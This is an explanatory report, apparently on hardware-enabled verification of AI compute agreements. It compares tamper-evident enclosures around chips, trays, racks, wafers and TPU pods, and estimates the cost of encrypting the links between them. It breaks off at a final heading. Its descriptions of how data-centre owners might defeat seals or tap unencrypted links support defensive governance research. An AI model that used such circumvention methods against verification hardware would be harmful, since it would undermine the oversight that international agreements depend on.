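# Tamper-evident boundaries for wafer-scale, rack-scale and pod-scale AI systems

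## What a guarantee boundary is and why its size is in question

A guarantee boundary is the physical limit inside which computing hardware is protected against tampering, so that an outsider can trust claims about what the hardware did. The idea appears in proposals for verifying rules on artificial intelligence, such as a cap on the computing power used for any one model. Such rules are hard to check from outside because the owner of a data centre wants to keep inspectors away from its code and data, and a rival state has little reason to take the owner's word. Several researchers have therefore suggested building the check into the hardware. They would seal AI accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running models) in a protected box with a small trustworthy processor that reports on their use.

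The simplest design gives each chip its own boundary, but an inspector can't judge a job that runs across many chips from a report on one. Suppose she visits a data centre under an agreement that caps training compute, picks one accelerator and gets a signed report showing that last month's operations were well under the cap. The accelerator is one of 72 in an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack whose chips exchange data over very fast links and can work as one machine. The report may be accurate, but it covers only 1/72 of the rack's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that each accelerator in a distributed job may look, in isolation, as though it were doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To judge the job, the inspector needs the other 71 reports, a record of how data moved among the chips, and some assurance that nobody has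 run an undeclared cable to a nearby machine. The server maker ASUS has met a similar commercial problem with the same rack. It no longer considers checking each server sufficient, and validates the rack as a whole.

So the box may have to enclose the whole rack, or a group of racks. Alternatively, 72 small boxes with trustworthy links between them might work as well.

### The flexHEG proposal

Much of the thinking about such boxes goes back to a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) develops the proposal from a concept by David Dalrymple. Within one country, a cloud provider might act as an intermediary and check on AI developers. Rival states may have no intermediary they all trust to see that much, so the hardware is supposed to do the checking instead.

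The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer, ideally placed between the accelerator and the rest of the world. It can observe the instructions and data going in and out, read some of the accelerator's internal state, and sign statements about what it has recorded. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can also authenticate messages to one another, so they can combine their records into one claim about a job that ran on thousands of chips. For instance, they could show that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. With suitable firmware, the processor can also enforce rules, such as halting a training run at a threshold or blocking the accelerator unless an approved update arrives every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, which is realistic for a small, simple part but much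 less so for a leading accelerator.

The secure enclosure is a physical barrier with sensors that surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone breaks in, circuitry in the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the claims. It can optionally also ruin the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuitry separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which is a sensible precaution because rival states would install the device in their own data centres.

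Neither the enclosure nor the processor provides much assurance alone. Without the enclosure, the owner can clip a probe to a wire, feed the processor false readings, reset its operation counter or extract its signing key, and the certificates it goes on issuing prove nothing. An intact enclosure without the processor doesn't show what the owner is training inside it. Cryptographic proofs that need no special hardware could in theory replace some of this protection, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* judges their computational overhead still far too high for AI workloads.

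Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full system. Some concern the processor, which must run general-purpose logic, keep accurate time, and accept updates only when enough of the parties named in advance have approved them. Others affect how large the enclosure can be, and these are in tension with each other. The enclosure should resist invasive attack, yet leave the hardware about as reliable as before, which means either permitting regular maintenance or tolerating failed parts. It should fit ordinary racks, cooling systems and network links, and rarely raise false alarms. It should also add little to the cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an increase of 1 to 2% would be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level backing.

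### Keys, signatures and seals

A signed claim can be trusted only if someone vouches for the key that signed it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into a chip, the chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The root of trust is the component whose keys and start-up code the other security checks rely on. In this example, it is the part of the chip that holds the secret numbers. If those numbers leak, every check built on them fails.

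Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware and configuration. A guarantee processor might attest that it started up with a particular version of the agreed rules. The inspector would then check that the version is the approved one and verify the signature against the maker's certificate. This works well against attacks over a network, but someone with physical access to the machine may be able to reach the signing key, or the wires that carry the readings, which is why there is interest in tamper-evident enclosures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that Nvidia did not intend the attestation and encryption features of its Hopper generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

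An enclosure is tamper-evident if an intrusion leaves a trace that an inspector or a remote check can find. A seal on the case is the simplest example. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the documentation for a commercial device that guards cryptographic keys, describes an internal module covered in epoxy that would show the marks of an attack. Entrust does not count the epoxy as tamper evidence because the sealed case hides it from inspection. A trace is useful only where someone can look, which is harder when the case is as big as a wardrobe and full of cables.

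A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and erases keys or disables the hardware. Designers often run a mesh of fine conductors through the wall. If a drill cuts a track, the mesh's electrical resistance changes and a circuit wipes the keys. The sensors must work even when the power is off, so they need a battery. IBM sells cryptographic processors with the top rating for this kind of protection under the US standard FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM model, and they think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

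A physically unclonable function (PUF) can do part of the same job without a battery. It is a measurement of an object's random physical features, used to derive a key that is lost if the object changes. In the example of the mesh in the wall, the device measures the mesh's random electrical features, computes its key from them and signs as usual. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurement changes and the device can no longer produce the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors, whose response time is closer to milliseconds.

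### Covert and overt adversaries

How much of this an enclosure needs depends on the owner it has to withstand. A covert adversary will cheat only if detection is unlikely. Petrie and Aarne's example from industry is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. A state that hides forbidden training runs while claiming to honour a treaty is also a covert adversary, with perhaps hundreds of specialists to call on. An overt adversary is willing to break the enclosure openly and keep using the hardware.

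Suppose an agreement requires only verification of past use. An owner who cheats secretly needs the other side to keep believing its certificates, and a broken seal would end that belief. An owner willing to defy the agreement openly doesn't need to fake certificates. It can stop producing them, and everyone will conclude that it is breaking the agreement. So the seals only need to guard against secret cheating, and evidence of tampering is enough for that, provided inspectors check a reasonable sample.

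The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that random inspections will find a flaw. If a fraction p of devices has a flaw, and inspectors check n devices at random with a method that never misses one, their chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% of devices altered, 300 checks give a chance of about 95%. The paper notes that a single discovery defeats the attacker, which reverses the usual position in computer security, where a single successful break-in defeats the defender. The calculation depends on a method that never misses a flaw, and some Cold War seals could apparently be beaten, though Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do this across a large share of a data centre without being noticed.

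For guarantees about future use, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past the guarantee processor. A state might promise never to train a model above some size on its accelerators, then change its mind two years later. It could openly cut open the enclosures, remove the guarantee processors and start training. The broken seals would reveal tampering that the state isn't trying to hide, but they wouldn't stop the training. Erasing the signing keys would not help much either, since an owner who has left the agreement no longer wants to sign anything.

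A gentler variant encrypts firmware that the accelerator needs to run, so that only the PUF key can decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated adversary needs to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

How many enclosures an attacker must open also depends on its goal. Stealing a model's weights may require compromising only one device, but evading a licensing rule may require compromising thousands or millions. In the second case, the size of the enclosure matters a good deal.

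### From one chip to a data centre

Petrie and Aarne list the places where the wall could go: around a single chip, around one accelerator's circuit board, around several accelerators within a tray (a removable drawer in the rack), around many accelerators within a rack, or around something larger. The largest enclosure would be the data centre itself. In the Blackwell version of the NVL72, for example, each board holds two accelerators and each compute tray holds two boards. The counts below are calculated from that layout and do not come from Petrie and Aarne.

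| Guarantee boundary | Enclosures for one rack | Accelerators in each enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 72 | 1 |
| Board | 36 | 2 |
| Compute tray | 18 | 4 |
| Rack | 1 | 72 |

Every boundary short of the rack leaves the switches that join the trays outside that enclosure.

Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack instead of fitting closely around one model of accelerator. But the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will fail or need servicing, and for security, nobody should open the enclosure once it is closed. A larger enclosure also has more surface where flaws can occur, and an attacker who defeats it gains access to everything inside. A manufacturer can add a chip-scale enclosure early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need something like a focused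 ion beam machine to alter the logic inside.

In a hypothetical site with 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators each, the owner wants to free 720 accelerators, or 1%, from supervision. The owner must break into 720 enclosures undetected if every chip has its own, but only ten if each rack has one. Inspectors who sample enclosures at random have about the same chance of finding a broken one per check, since 1% are broken either way, but 300 checks cover 30% of the racks and only about 0.4% of the chips. Rack enclosures therefore reduce the owner's total work unless each is at least 72 times as hard to open undetected as a chip enclosure.

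*Verification for International AI Governance* nonetheless prefers pods, its word for larger enclosures of hardware, when it discusses licences that hardware needs to run at full capacity. Its reason is that the models most in need of governance need more than one chip to train or run. This is a good argument for making claims about the whole group of chips, but a weaker one for putting the group in a single enclosure, because guarantee processors in separate enclosures can combine their records as long as they can protect the traffic between them at the speed the accelerators need.

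### What exists at the end of 2026

Most of this has yet to be built. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, and thought that a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million might reach deployment in two to four years if integration proved straightforward. As 2026 ends, nobody appears to sell a data-centre accelerator that combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation of workloads on AI accelerators still needs research and development before it is good enough for governance.

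Some of the pieces do exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes the same approach. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and jonathan h's recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong describes work on sensor layers and conductive traces. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), from BSides Las Vegas, presented a prototype meant to respond to tampering by physically destroying the chip. Results from eight tests on an old Nvidia P100 ranged from a pulverised chip to an intact one, and the prototype had not yet been connected to a tamper sensor.

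The most finished product is for the smallest boundary on the list. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AMD introduced chips that have a sensor layer bonded across the back and will not start up if someone disturbs or removes it. They are reconfigurable chips for defence, infrastructure and finance, not accelerators for training large models.

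Other researchers would rather not depend on a trusted processor beside the accelerator. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on the cables that record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster, for auditors to check later. They estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. The scheme in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper of June 2026, depends on guards, access controls and inspection.

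Nobody appears to have built or announced a tamper-evident enclosure for a whole AI rack. Metal enclosures of that size are available, but for a different purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires shielded rack enclosures around systems that process the models it covers, to block electromagnetic leaks. Such an enclosure can block leaks without showing whether anyone has opened it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels*, the product of a three-week research sprint, sketches a sheet-metal enclosure for up to eight Nvidia Blackwell racks, with doors for maintenance. That enclosure is also meant to stop covert signals, and it relies on guards and unannounced inspections to protect the metal itself.

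## What counts as one machine in wafer-scale systems, NVL72 racks and TPU pods

AI hardware vendors use the word "machine" for things of very different sizes, so their usage doesn't help much in deciding where to put a tamper-evident boundary. Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at Nvidia, describes a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one coherent machine, but also says that the platform treats the data centre as the unit of compute. In Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a "single unified machine" is whatever part of a pod a customer rents.

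A better test is physical, based on which accelerators share links so fast that software can treat them as one large accelerator. Each design has such links, called the scale-up network: NVLink in Nvidia's racks and the inter-chip interconnect in Google's pods. A slower scale-out network joins these groups of accelerators into a cluster. If the guarantee boundary encloses the whole scale-up network, only the slower traffic crosses it. If the boundary cuts through the scale-up network, the fastest links run outside the protected space, where the owner could tap them or connect them to other equipment. Those links then need encryption or some other protection fast enough to keep up with them.

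Three kinds of model data travel on these links. Weights are the numbers a model learns, activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, and gradients are the corrections that training computes for the weights.

### Cerebras: the wafer and its housing

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves almost the whole 300 mm wafer in one piece and sells it as a single accelerator. According to Lockwood's notes on the hardware, the current wafer design has 84 chip-sized areas with about 10,700 cores in each. These roughly 900,000 cores share 44 GB of on-wafer memory.

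Until August 2026, Cerebras's product was the CS-3, a liquid-cooled box about 71 cm high with one wafer inside. Two of them fit in a rack but work as independent systems, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). Cerebras (2026) then announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, and said shipments would begin that quarter. Each wafer has the same number of cores and the same memory as the one in the CS-3 but runs about twice as fast. The wafers stand upright at the back of the rack, each in its own housing, which Cerebras calls a backpack.

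Most communication between cores stays on the wafer. Cerebras puts the total bandwidth of the on-wafer network at 53.5 petabytes per second, nearly 180,000 times the 2.4 terabits (0.3 terabytes) per second carried by the links out of each wafer. The ratio exaggerates the wafer's advantage, because the larger figure adds up many short hops between neighbouring cores, but the gap does affect how people use the system. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) argues that the outside links are too slow to spread one layer's experts (the sub-networks among which many large models divide a layer) over several wafers. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer whole layers and passes activations from one wafer to the next. This is a good reason to treat the wafer as the scale-up network, although ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026)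 applies the term to the whole CS-4 rack.

The outside links leave through modules at the top and bottom edges of the wafer. Each module contains a reprogrammable chip that translates Cerebras's own signals into standard Ethernet. Operators can connect the wafers through ordinary Ethernet switches or directly to one another, within a rack or across racks. Xie and colleagues infer that, with direct links, the modules can also forward data from one wafer to the next. They therefore help route data, so a guarantee boundary ought to include them, and Cerebras already puts them inside the backpack.

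Cerebras' *Weight Streaming Execution* describes a training process in which a server called MemoryX stores the model's weights outside the wafer. MemoryX sends the first layer's weights to the wafer, which applies them to a batch of training data and keeps the resulting activations in its own memory. MemoryX then sends the remaining layers one at a time. After the last layer, it sends them all again in reverse order, and the wafer computes each layer's gradients and sends them back. MemoryX uses the gradients to update its stored weights. If the job uses several wafers, another set of machines called SwarmX copies the weights to all of them and adds up their gradients on the way back to MemoryX. The ALCF at Argonne National Laboratory describes MemoryX and SwarmX as part of a supporting cluster of ordinary processors.

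So a box around the wafer encloses most of the arithmetic of training but not the model. Cerebras reports that a team at Sandia National Laboratories trained a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 2 TB, about 45 times the wafer's memory. Sending all the weights once through the CS-3's 1.2 Tb/s of links would take at least 13 seconds. A guarantee processor at the wall of the box could monitor every weight going in and every gradient coming out, which is an unusually good view of a training job. It couldn't monitor the weights in MemoryX, where the owner could copy or alter them without touching the enclosure. A boundary around the wafer is therefore enough to support a claim about how much arithmetic the wafer did, but a claim about which model the training produced also needs some check on MemoryX.

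The arrangement changes when people use a finished model. Cerebras said in 2025 that its inference service keeps all of a model's weights in on-wafer memory, so a large model needs many wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 wafers to handle its longest inputs and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Twenty wafers have 880 GB of memory, just enough for that many weights at half a byte each. They would need seven CS-4 racks, and 40 wafers would need 14. An inspector with a report from one backpack would have information on at most about a twentieth of the machine, much as a report from one accelerator covers only a small part of an NVL72.

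She might also be missing the accelerators that process the user's prompt. Cerebras offers to pair the CS-4 with AMD or Amazon accelerators for this step, and the wafers then use the result to write the answer. A later system, the CS-6, may hold more of the model inside each box. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes plans to make room for it by stacking extra memory on top of the wafer.

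Power for the CS-4 enters at the top of the rack. Power supplies at the front convert it to 54.5 volts DC, and converters about half a millimetre from the wafer do the final conversion. Water reaches the backpacks through pipes along the sides of the rack, with valves that let a technician disconnect one backpack without draining the system. Outsiders have published different estimates of the CS-4's power. Xie and colleagues put a rack at 125 to 135 kW, or 42 to 45 kW per wafer. ServeTheHome estimates about 54 kW per wafer, which is double its 27 kW estimate for the older wafer. Xie and colleagues put the older wafer at 23 kW.

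The backpack is the obvious enclosure to seal. It already surrounds the wafer, its cooling, its control electronics and its network modules. Direct current, water and optical fibre have to pass through its wall. Cerebras designed it to speed up manufacturing and installation, so it would still need tamper sensors. The older CS-3 box is even more self-contained. Cerebras describes a closed water loop inside it and a dozen standard Ethernet links to the outside.

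### NVL72: 27 trays that share a spine

An NVL72 has no natural enclosure smaller than the rack. Nvidia's *Hardware*, the documentation for its own Blackwell version (the DGX GB200), lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, each about 4.5 cm high. Each compute tray has four accelerators and two host processors and runs its own copy of an operating system, so the rack looks like 18 servers to a system administrator.

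Judged by how its accelerators are connected, an NVL72 rack looks like one machine. Connectors at the back of each compute tray plug into a backplane of copper cables that leads to the switch trays. Each switch tray contains two switch chips, for a total of 18 in the rack. Each chip has 72 ports, so the rack has 1,296 ports, or 18 for each of its 72 accelerators. These numbers fit a layout in which every accelerator has one link to every switch chip and any two accelerators are only one switch apart.

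Nvidia rates a switch tray at 57.6 Tb/s in each direction. The rack's nine switch trays carry about 518 Tb/s, or 7.2 Tb/s per accelerator and 28.8 Tb/s per compute tray. Each compute tray also has four 400 Gb/s ports to the scale-out network, which gives the whole rack 28.8 Tb/s of scale-out capacity. The NVLink capacity crossing a wall around one compute tray therefore equals the scale-out capacity crossing a wall around the whole rack. Putting each of the 18 compute trays in its own box means protecting NVLink connections with 18 times the rack's scale-out capacity, in addition to the scale-out links, which need protection in either case.

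Putting each compute tray in its own box leaves the switch trays outside. The switch trays also run the software that manages NVLink, and each switch has a serial port for direct console access. An owner who controls the switches may be able to change which accelerators can communicate without opening any compute tray, so the switch trays would need their own boxes or some way to prove their configuration.

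If the boundary enclosed a whole rack, inspectors would still have to account for roughly 150 cables. The compute trays have 72 scale-out ports and up to 72 more for storage and management traffic. Smaller management cables run to two switches inside the rack, and those switches need their own connection to the outside.

The trays share their power and cooling. Cables from a remote panel feed eight power shelves, which put direct current at about 50 volts onto a metal bar that runs the height of the rack. The rack draws about 120 kW and the shelves can together supply 264 kW, so the rack could keep running if half of them failed. Coolant flows through shared vertical pipes, called manifolds, and then through metal plates on the processors and accelerators. Fans blow air over everything else in the tray, so a sealed box around a GB200 tray or rack would need to let air through or cool it inside.

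Vera Rubin, the next generation, keeps the 72 accelerators but increases the bandwidth both within the rack and across its boundary. Aubrey gives 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per accelerator, counting both directions, which is double the Blackwell figure. The tray is now fully liquid-cooled, which should make it easier to seal. Cerebras, a competitor with an interest in criticizing the wiring, says about 5,000 cables run through the rack's spine. Scale-out bandwidth has quadrupled to 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator, or about 115 Tb/s for the rack. An accelerator's NVLink capacity was 18 times its share of the scale-out network on Blackwell and is nine times on Vera Rubin. A rack-sized wall still avoids cutting the fastest links, though more of each accelerator's bandwidth now crosses it.

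Nvidia says it ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. At that rate, enclosing each rack would require over 1,000 new enclosures a month, while enclosing each compute tray separately would require over 18,000, plus protection for the switches.

The same article describes a container that Nvidia plans to supply with the manufacturer Foxconn. It would hold seven racks, with 504 accelerators in total, and its servers and cooling equipment would be assembled at the factory. The container doesn't extend the scale-up network, since each NVLink group still has 72 accelerators. But it is a closed shell that the maker fits out before the owner takes possession, so a tamper-evident version might be simpler to arrange than seven enclosures built on site. Nvidia's aim is to speed up construction, which it says the container can cut from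 about six months to as little as 14 days on a prepared site.

Nvidia's scale-up network will probably grow. Its planned Kyber NVL144 rack would have twice as many accelerators as NVL72, if the numbers in both names refer to the same thing. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions rumours of a delay from 2027 to 2028. The smallest box around the whole network would presumably still be a single rack.

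### TPU pods: a machine made of many racks

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) have had a scale-up network larger than a rack for years. In a 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues at Google described the TPU v4 system, which was built from cubes of 64 chips, four along each edge. Each cube filled one rack. Google lists a full TPU v4 pod at 4,096 chips, or 64 cubes. Electrical links joined the chips inside a cube. Optical fibres joined the cubes through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another without reading the data it carries.

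The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each row loops back to its beginning, so every chip has links to six neighbours. A box around one chip therefore cuts six links. A box around a tray of four chips in a square cuts 16, or four per chip. A rack is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube with 16 chips on each of its six faces, so a box around it cuts 96 links, or 1.5 per chip. A cube with n chips along each edge has 6n² links through its walls and n³ chips inside, which is 6/n links per chip. Halving the links per chip therefore takes eight times as many chips, so reaching 0.75 requires a box of 512 chips, or eight racks. The number reaches zero only when the box contains the whole pod.

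Today's pods are bigger, with up to 9,216 liquid-cooled chips in a pod of Ironwood, the newest generation that Google Cloud lists as generally available. In November 2026 Google still marked its eighth-generation chips as "coming soon". *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a torus of 9,600 TPU 8t training chips, which Google calls a superpod. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports four chips per tray and 300 racks per superpod, which gives 32 chips per rack, half as many as in a TPU v4 rack.

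Smaller racks have more links per chip crossing their boundaries. If the 32 chips form a 4 × 4 × 2 block, 64 links leave the rack, or two per chip. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth per chip. Divided over six links per chip, about 205 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth would cross each rack's boundary.

The optical switches add a difficulty that the copper backplane of an NVL72 doesn't have, because they can divide a pod into slices of any size or shape, and each slice works as its own machine. When a chip fails, the system can drop it, bring in a spare and resume the job from a saved copy without anyone moving a cable. Photographs of every fibre in the hall would therefore show an inspector which chips could work together, but not which ones did. To support a claim about one training job, the guarantee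 processors would need a membership record, a signed list of the trays, switches and other parts that made up the machine. They would have to update it whenever the switches changed the slice.

Google's TPU 8i, meant mainly for running models, is laid out differently. Each tray has four chips and 16 external links. Copper cables join eight trays into a group of 32 chips, using 11 of those links. The 11 appears to be a per-tray figure, which would leave five links on each tray and 40 on the group, enough for one optical link to each of the 35 other groups in a full pod. A box around a group would then have 40 scale-up links to protect, compared with 64 for the same number of 8t chips in a block. The whole pod has 1,152 chips, up to 1,024 of them active. It is much smaller than an 8t superpod, but at 32 chips per rack it would still fill 36 racks.

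A training job can span more than one superpod. Each 8t chip also has 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, and Google's Virgo network can link over 134,000 of the chips, about 14 superpods. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can spread one training job over more than a million chips. They also describe a feature that lets a chip's memory exchange data with network cards and storage without going through the host processor, so a monitor that watched only the host would miss that traffic.

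When Google announced Ironwood in 2025, it said that a full pod draws nearly 10 MW. A very rough estimate for the 8t superpod is about 14 MW, or a little under 50 kW per rack, based on Google's claims that it has nearly three times Ironwood's computing power per pod and up to twice its performance per watt. Google cools the chips with liquid and, starting with the 8t, the optical components too.

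A boundary around the whole scale-up network of an 8t superpod would have to enclose 300 racks and their optical switches, so it would be the size of a room or a building. The practical alternative is to put the boundary around a tray or a rack and protect the links that leave it.

Until recently, all this hardware sat in buildings that Google ran, so customers had little chance to tamper with it. But Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres.

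### The possible boundaries side by side

The table below mixes vendors' specifications with outside estimates and calculations. The CS-4 power figure comes from Xie and colleagues. The NVL72 tray power is the rack's 120 kW divided by 18, so it includes a share of the switches' power. All the 8t power figures rest on the rough estimate above, and the 8t link figures assume that the chips in a tray and a rack form regular blocks. NVLink bandwidth is for one direction. Google's 19.2 Tb/s may count both directions, in which case the scale-up figures for the TPU tray and rack should be halved.

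| Possible boundary | Accelerators inside | Power | Links that cross the boundary | Holds the whole scale-up network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 box | 1 wafer | 23–27 kW | 1.2 Tb/s Ethernet | Yes |
| Cerebras CS-4 backpack | 1 wafer | 42–45 kW | 2.4 Tb/s Ethernet or direct wafer links | Yes, and the smallest box that does |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 3 wafers | 125–135 kW | Up to 7.2 Tb/s | Yes |
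| NVL72 compute tray | 4 | Under 7 kW (GB200) | NVLink: 28.8 Tb/s (GB200) or 57.6 Tb/s (Vera Rubin), plus scale-out and storage | No |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | About 120 kW (GB200) | Scale-out: 28.8 Tb/s (GB200) or 115 Tb/s (Vera Rubin), plus storage | Yes, and the smallest box that does |
| TPU 8t tray | 4 | About 6 kW | Scale-up: 51 Tb/s, plus 1.6 Tb/s scale-out | No |
| TPU 8t rack | 32 | Just under 50 kW | Scale-up: 205 Tb/s, plus 12.8 Tb/s scale-out | No |
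| TPU 8t superpod (300 racks) | 9,600 | About 14 MW | Scale-out: 3,840 Tb/s | Yes, and the smallest box that does |

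## Encrypting links between smaller enclosures or enclosing the links

The guarantee boundary can stay smaller than a rack or a pod if the hardware can protect data on the links between enclosures. Any link that carries readable data must lie inside the boundary. If a link crosses the wall, the hardware must encrypt and authenticate the data at the crossing. Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to the smallest boundary, a wall around a single chip, where the chip should ideally encrypt whatever leaves it.

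Suppose an NVL72 has 18 sealed compute trays but sends unencrypted data between them over NVLink. The owner replaces a switch tray with a look-alike that copies some of the traffic to undeclared accelerators and feeds their results back. All 18 seals are intact, and each guarantee processor reports its own tray's work accurately, but the total for the job is too low because it omits the undeclared accelerators' work. Encrypting the traffic between trays prevents those accelerators from reading it, and authenticating it lets the trays reject whatever the accelerators send back.

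The NVL72 could be sealed either as a whole rack or tray by tray. A TPU pod would practically have to be split into smaller enclosures, because its scale-up network fills a building. Cerebras's backpack is already big enough to enclose the wafer, but the machines that store and update the model during training sit outside it.

### Encryption when the attacker owns the data

Encrypting the messages on these links isn't enough. Encryption is usually meant to keep secrets from outsiders, but the likely attacker here owns the data centre and may know exactly what a message contains.

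The standard method for fast links is AES-GCM. The sender uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the bits back. Because the stream doesn't depend on the data, the hardware can prepare it in advance, and Petrie and Aarne expect this step to add almost no delay.

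An owner who knows the original message can compare it with the encrypted version, work out the stream of bits used to encrypt it and use that stream to encrypt a different message of the same length. AES-GCM prevents this by adding a tag, a short code computed from the encrypted data and the key. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the receiver computes its own tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone sends it again. Even one repeated counter value under the same key could let an attacker infer the key, so Nvidia's software replaces the key before the counter runs out.

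With these protections, guarantee processors can restrict a training run to a fixed set of accelerators by giving keys only to those accelerators. If the hardware is too slow to encrypt all the traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudorandom sample of it, which takes a small fraction of the computation. This would probably catch an owner who replaced a lot of the data, but it would leave the data readable, so hidden accelerators could still use it.

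### What encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an Nvidia H100, an accelerator from the Hopper generation. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They multiply this by the bandwidth of a link and divide by the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers:

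- NVLink carries 900 GB/s, so encrypting it takes 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3% of the total.
- The accelerator's memory carries 3,000 GB/s, so encrypting that takes about 11%.

Their line for PCIe, the connection that leads from the accelerator towards the scale-out network, misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 GB/s, which is the memory's figure. That would give 11% again, but the stated result of 0.5% matches the 128 GB/s they give for PCIe elsewhere, so the result is right.

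The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies matrices, and its matrix circuits aren't suited to AES. The percentages are therefore better as a rough guide to the size and energy use of a dedicated encryption circuit than as a forecast of how much encryption would slow the accelerator.

The same method works for Vera Rubin, where each accelerator has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.4 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth. These are totals for both directions, which is what matters here because an accelerator has to encrypt everything it sends and decrypt everything it receives. Aubrey gives half the scale-out figure, 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second, because makers of network cards normally quote one direction.

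In the table below, the H100 column is Petrie and Aarne's estimate with the PCIe line corrected. The Vera Rubin column is a new calculation from Aubrey's bandwidths. It assumes the chip performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, half the 4-bit rate Aubrey gives for training.

| Traffic to encrypt | H100 | Vera Rubin accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the scale-out network | 128 GB/s, 0.5% | 400 GB/s, 0.2% |
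| NVLink | 900 GB/s, 3% | 3,600 GB/s, 1.5% |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s, 11% | 22,000 GB/s, 9% |

If each Vera Rubin compute tray has its own enclosure, the hardware must encrypt both NVLink and scale-out traffic, about 4 TB/s per accelerator. Enclosing the whole rack instead reduces this by 90%, because only the scale-out traffic must be encrypted. For all 72 accelerators, the total falls from 288 to 29 TB/s, not counting storage and management cables.

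But 1.5% is also a small amount of arithmetic, so a better reason to prefer the rack is that companies other than Nvidia can supply the encryption. Petrie and Aarne note that network cards with built-in encryption already handle up to 800 Gb/s, so two of them could encrypt one Vera Rubin accelerator's scale-out traffic. Encrypting its NVLink traffic would take 18 cards of the same speed. Data-centre operators can also replace the network card with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. Rival states could therefore agree on a card whose design they had all inspected and use it at the wall of a rack, whereas at the wall of a tray they would have to rely on encryption circuits inside Nvidia's own chips, whose design is proprietary.

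### Nvidia's encrypted rack

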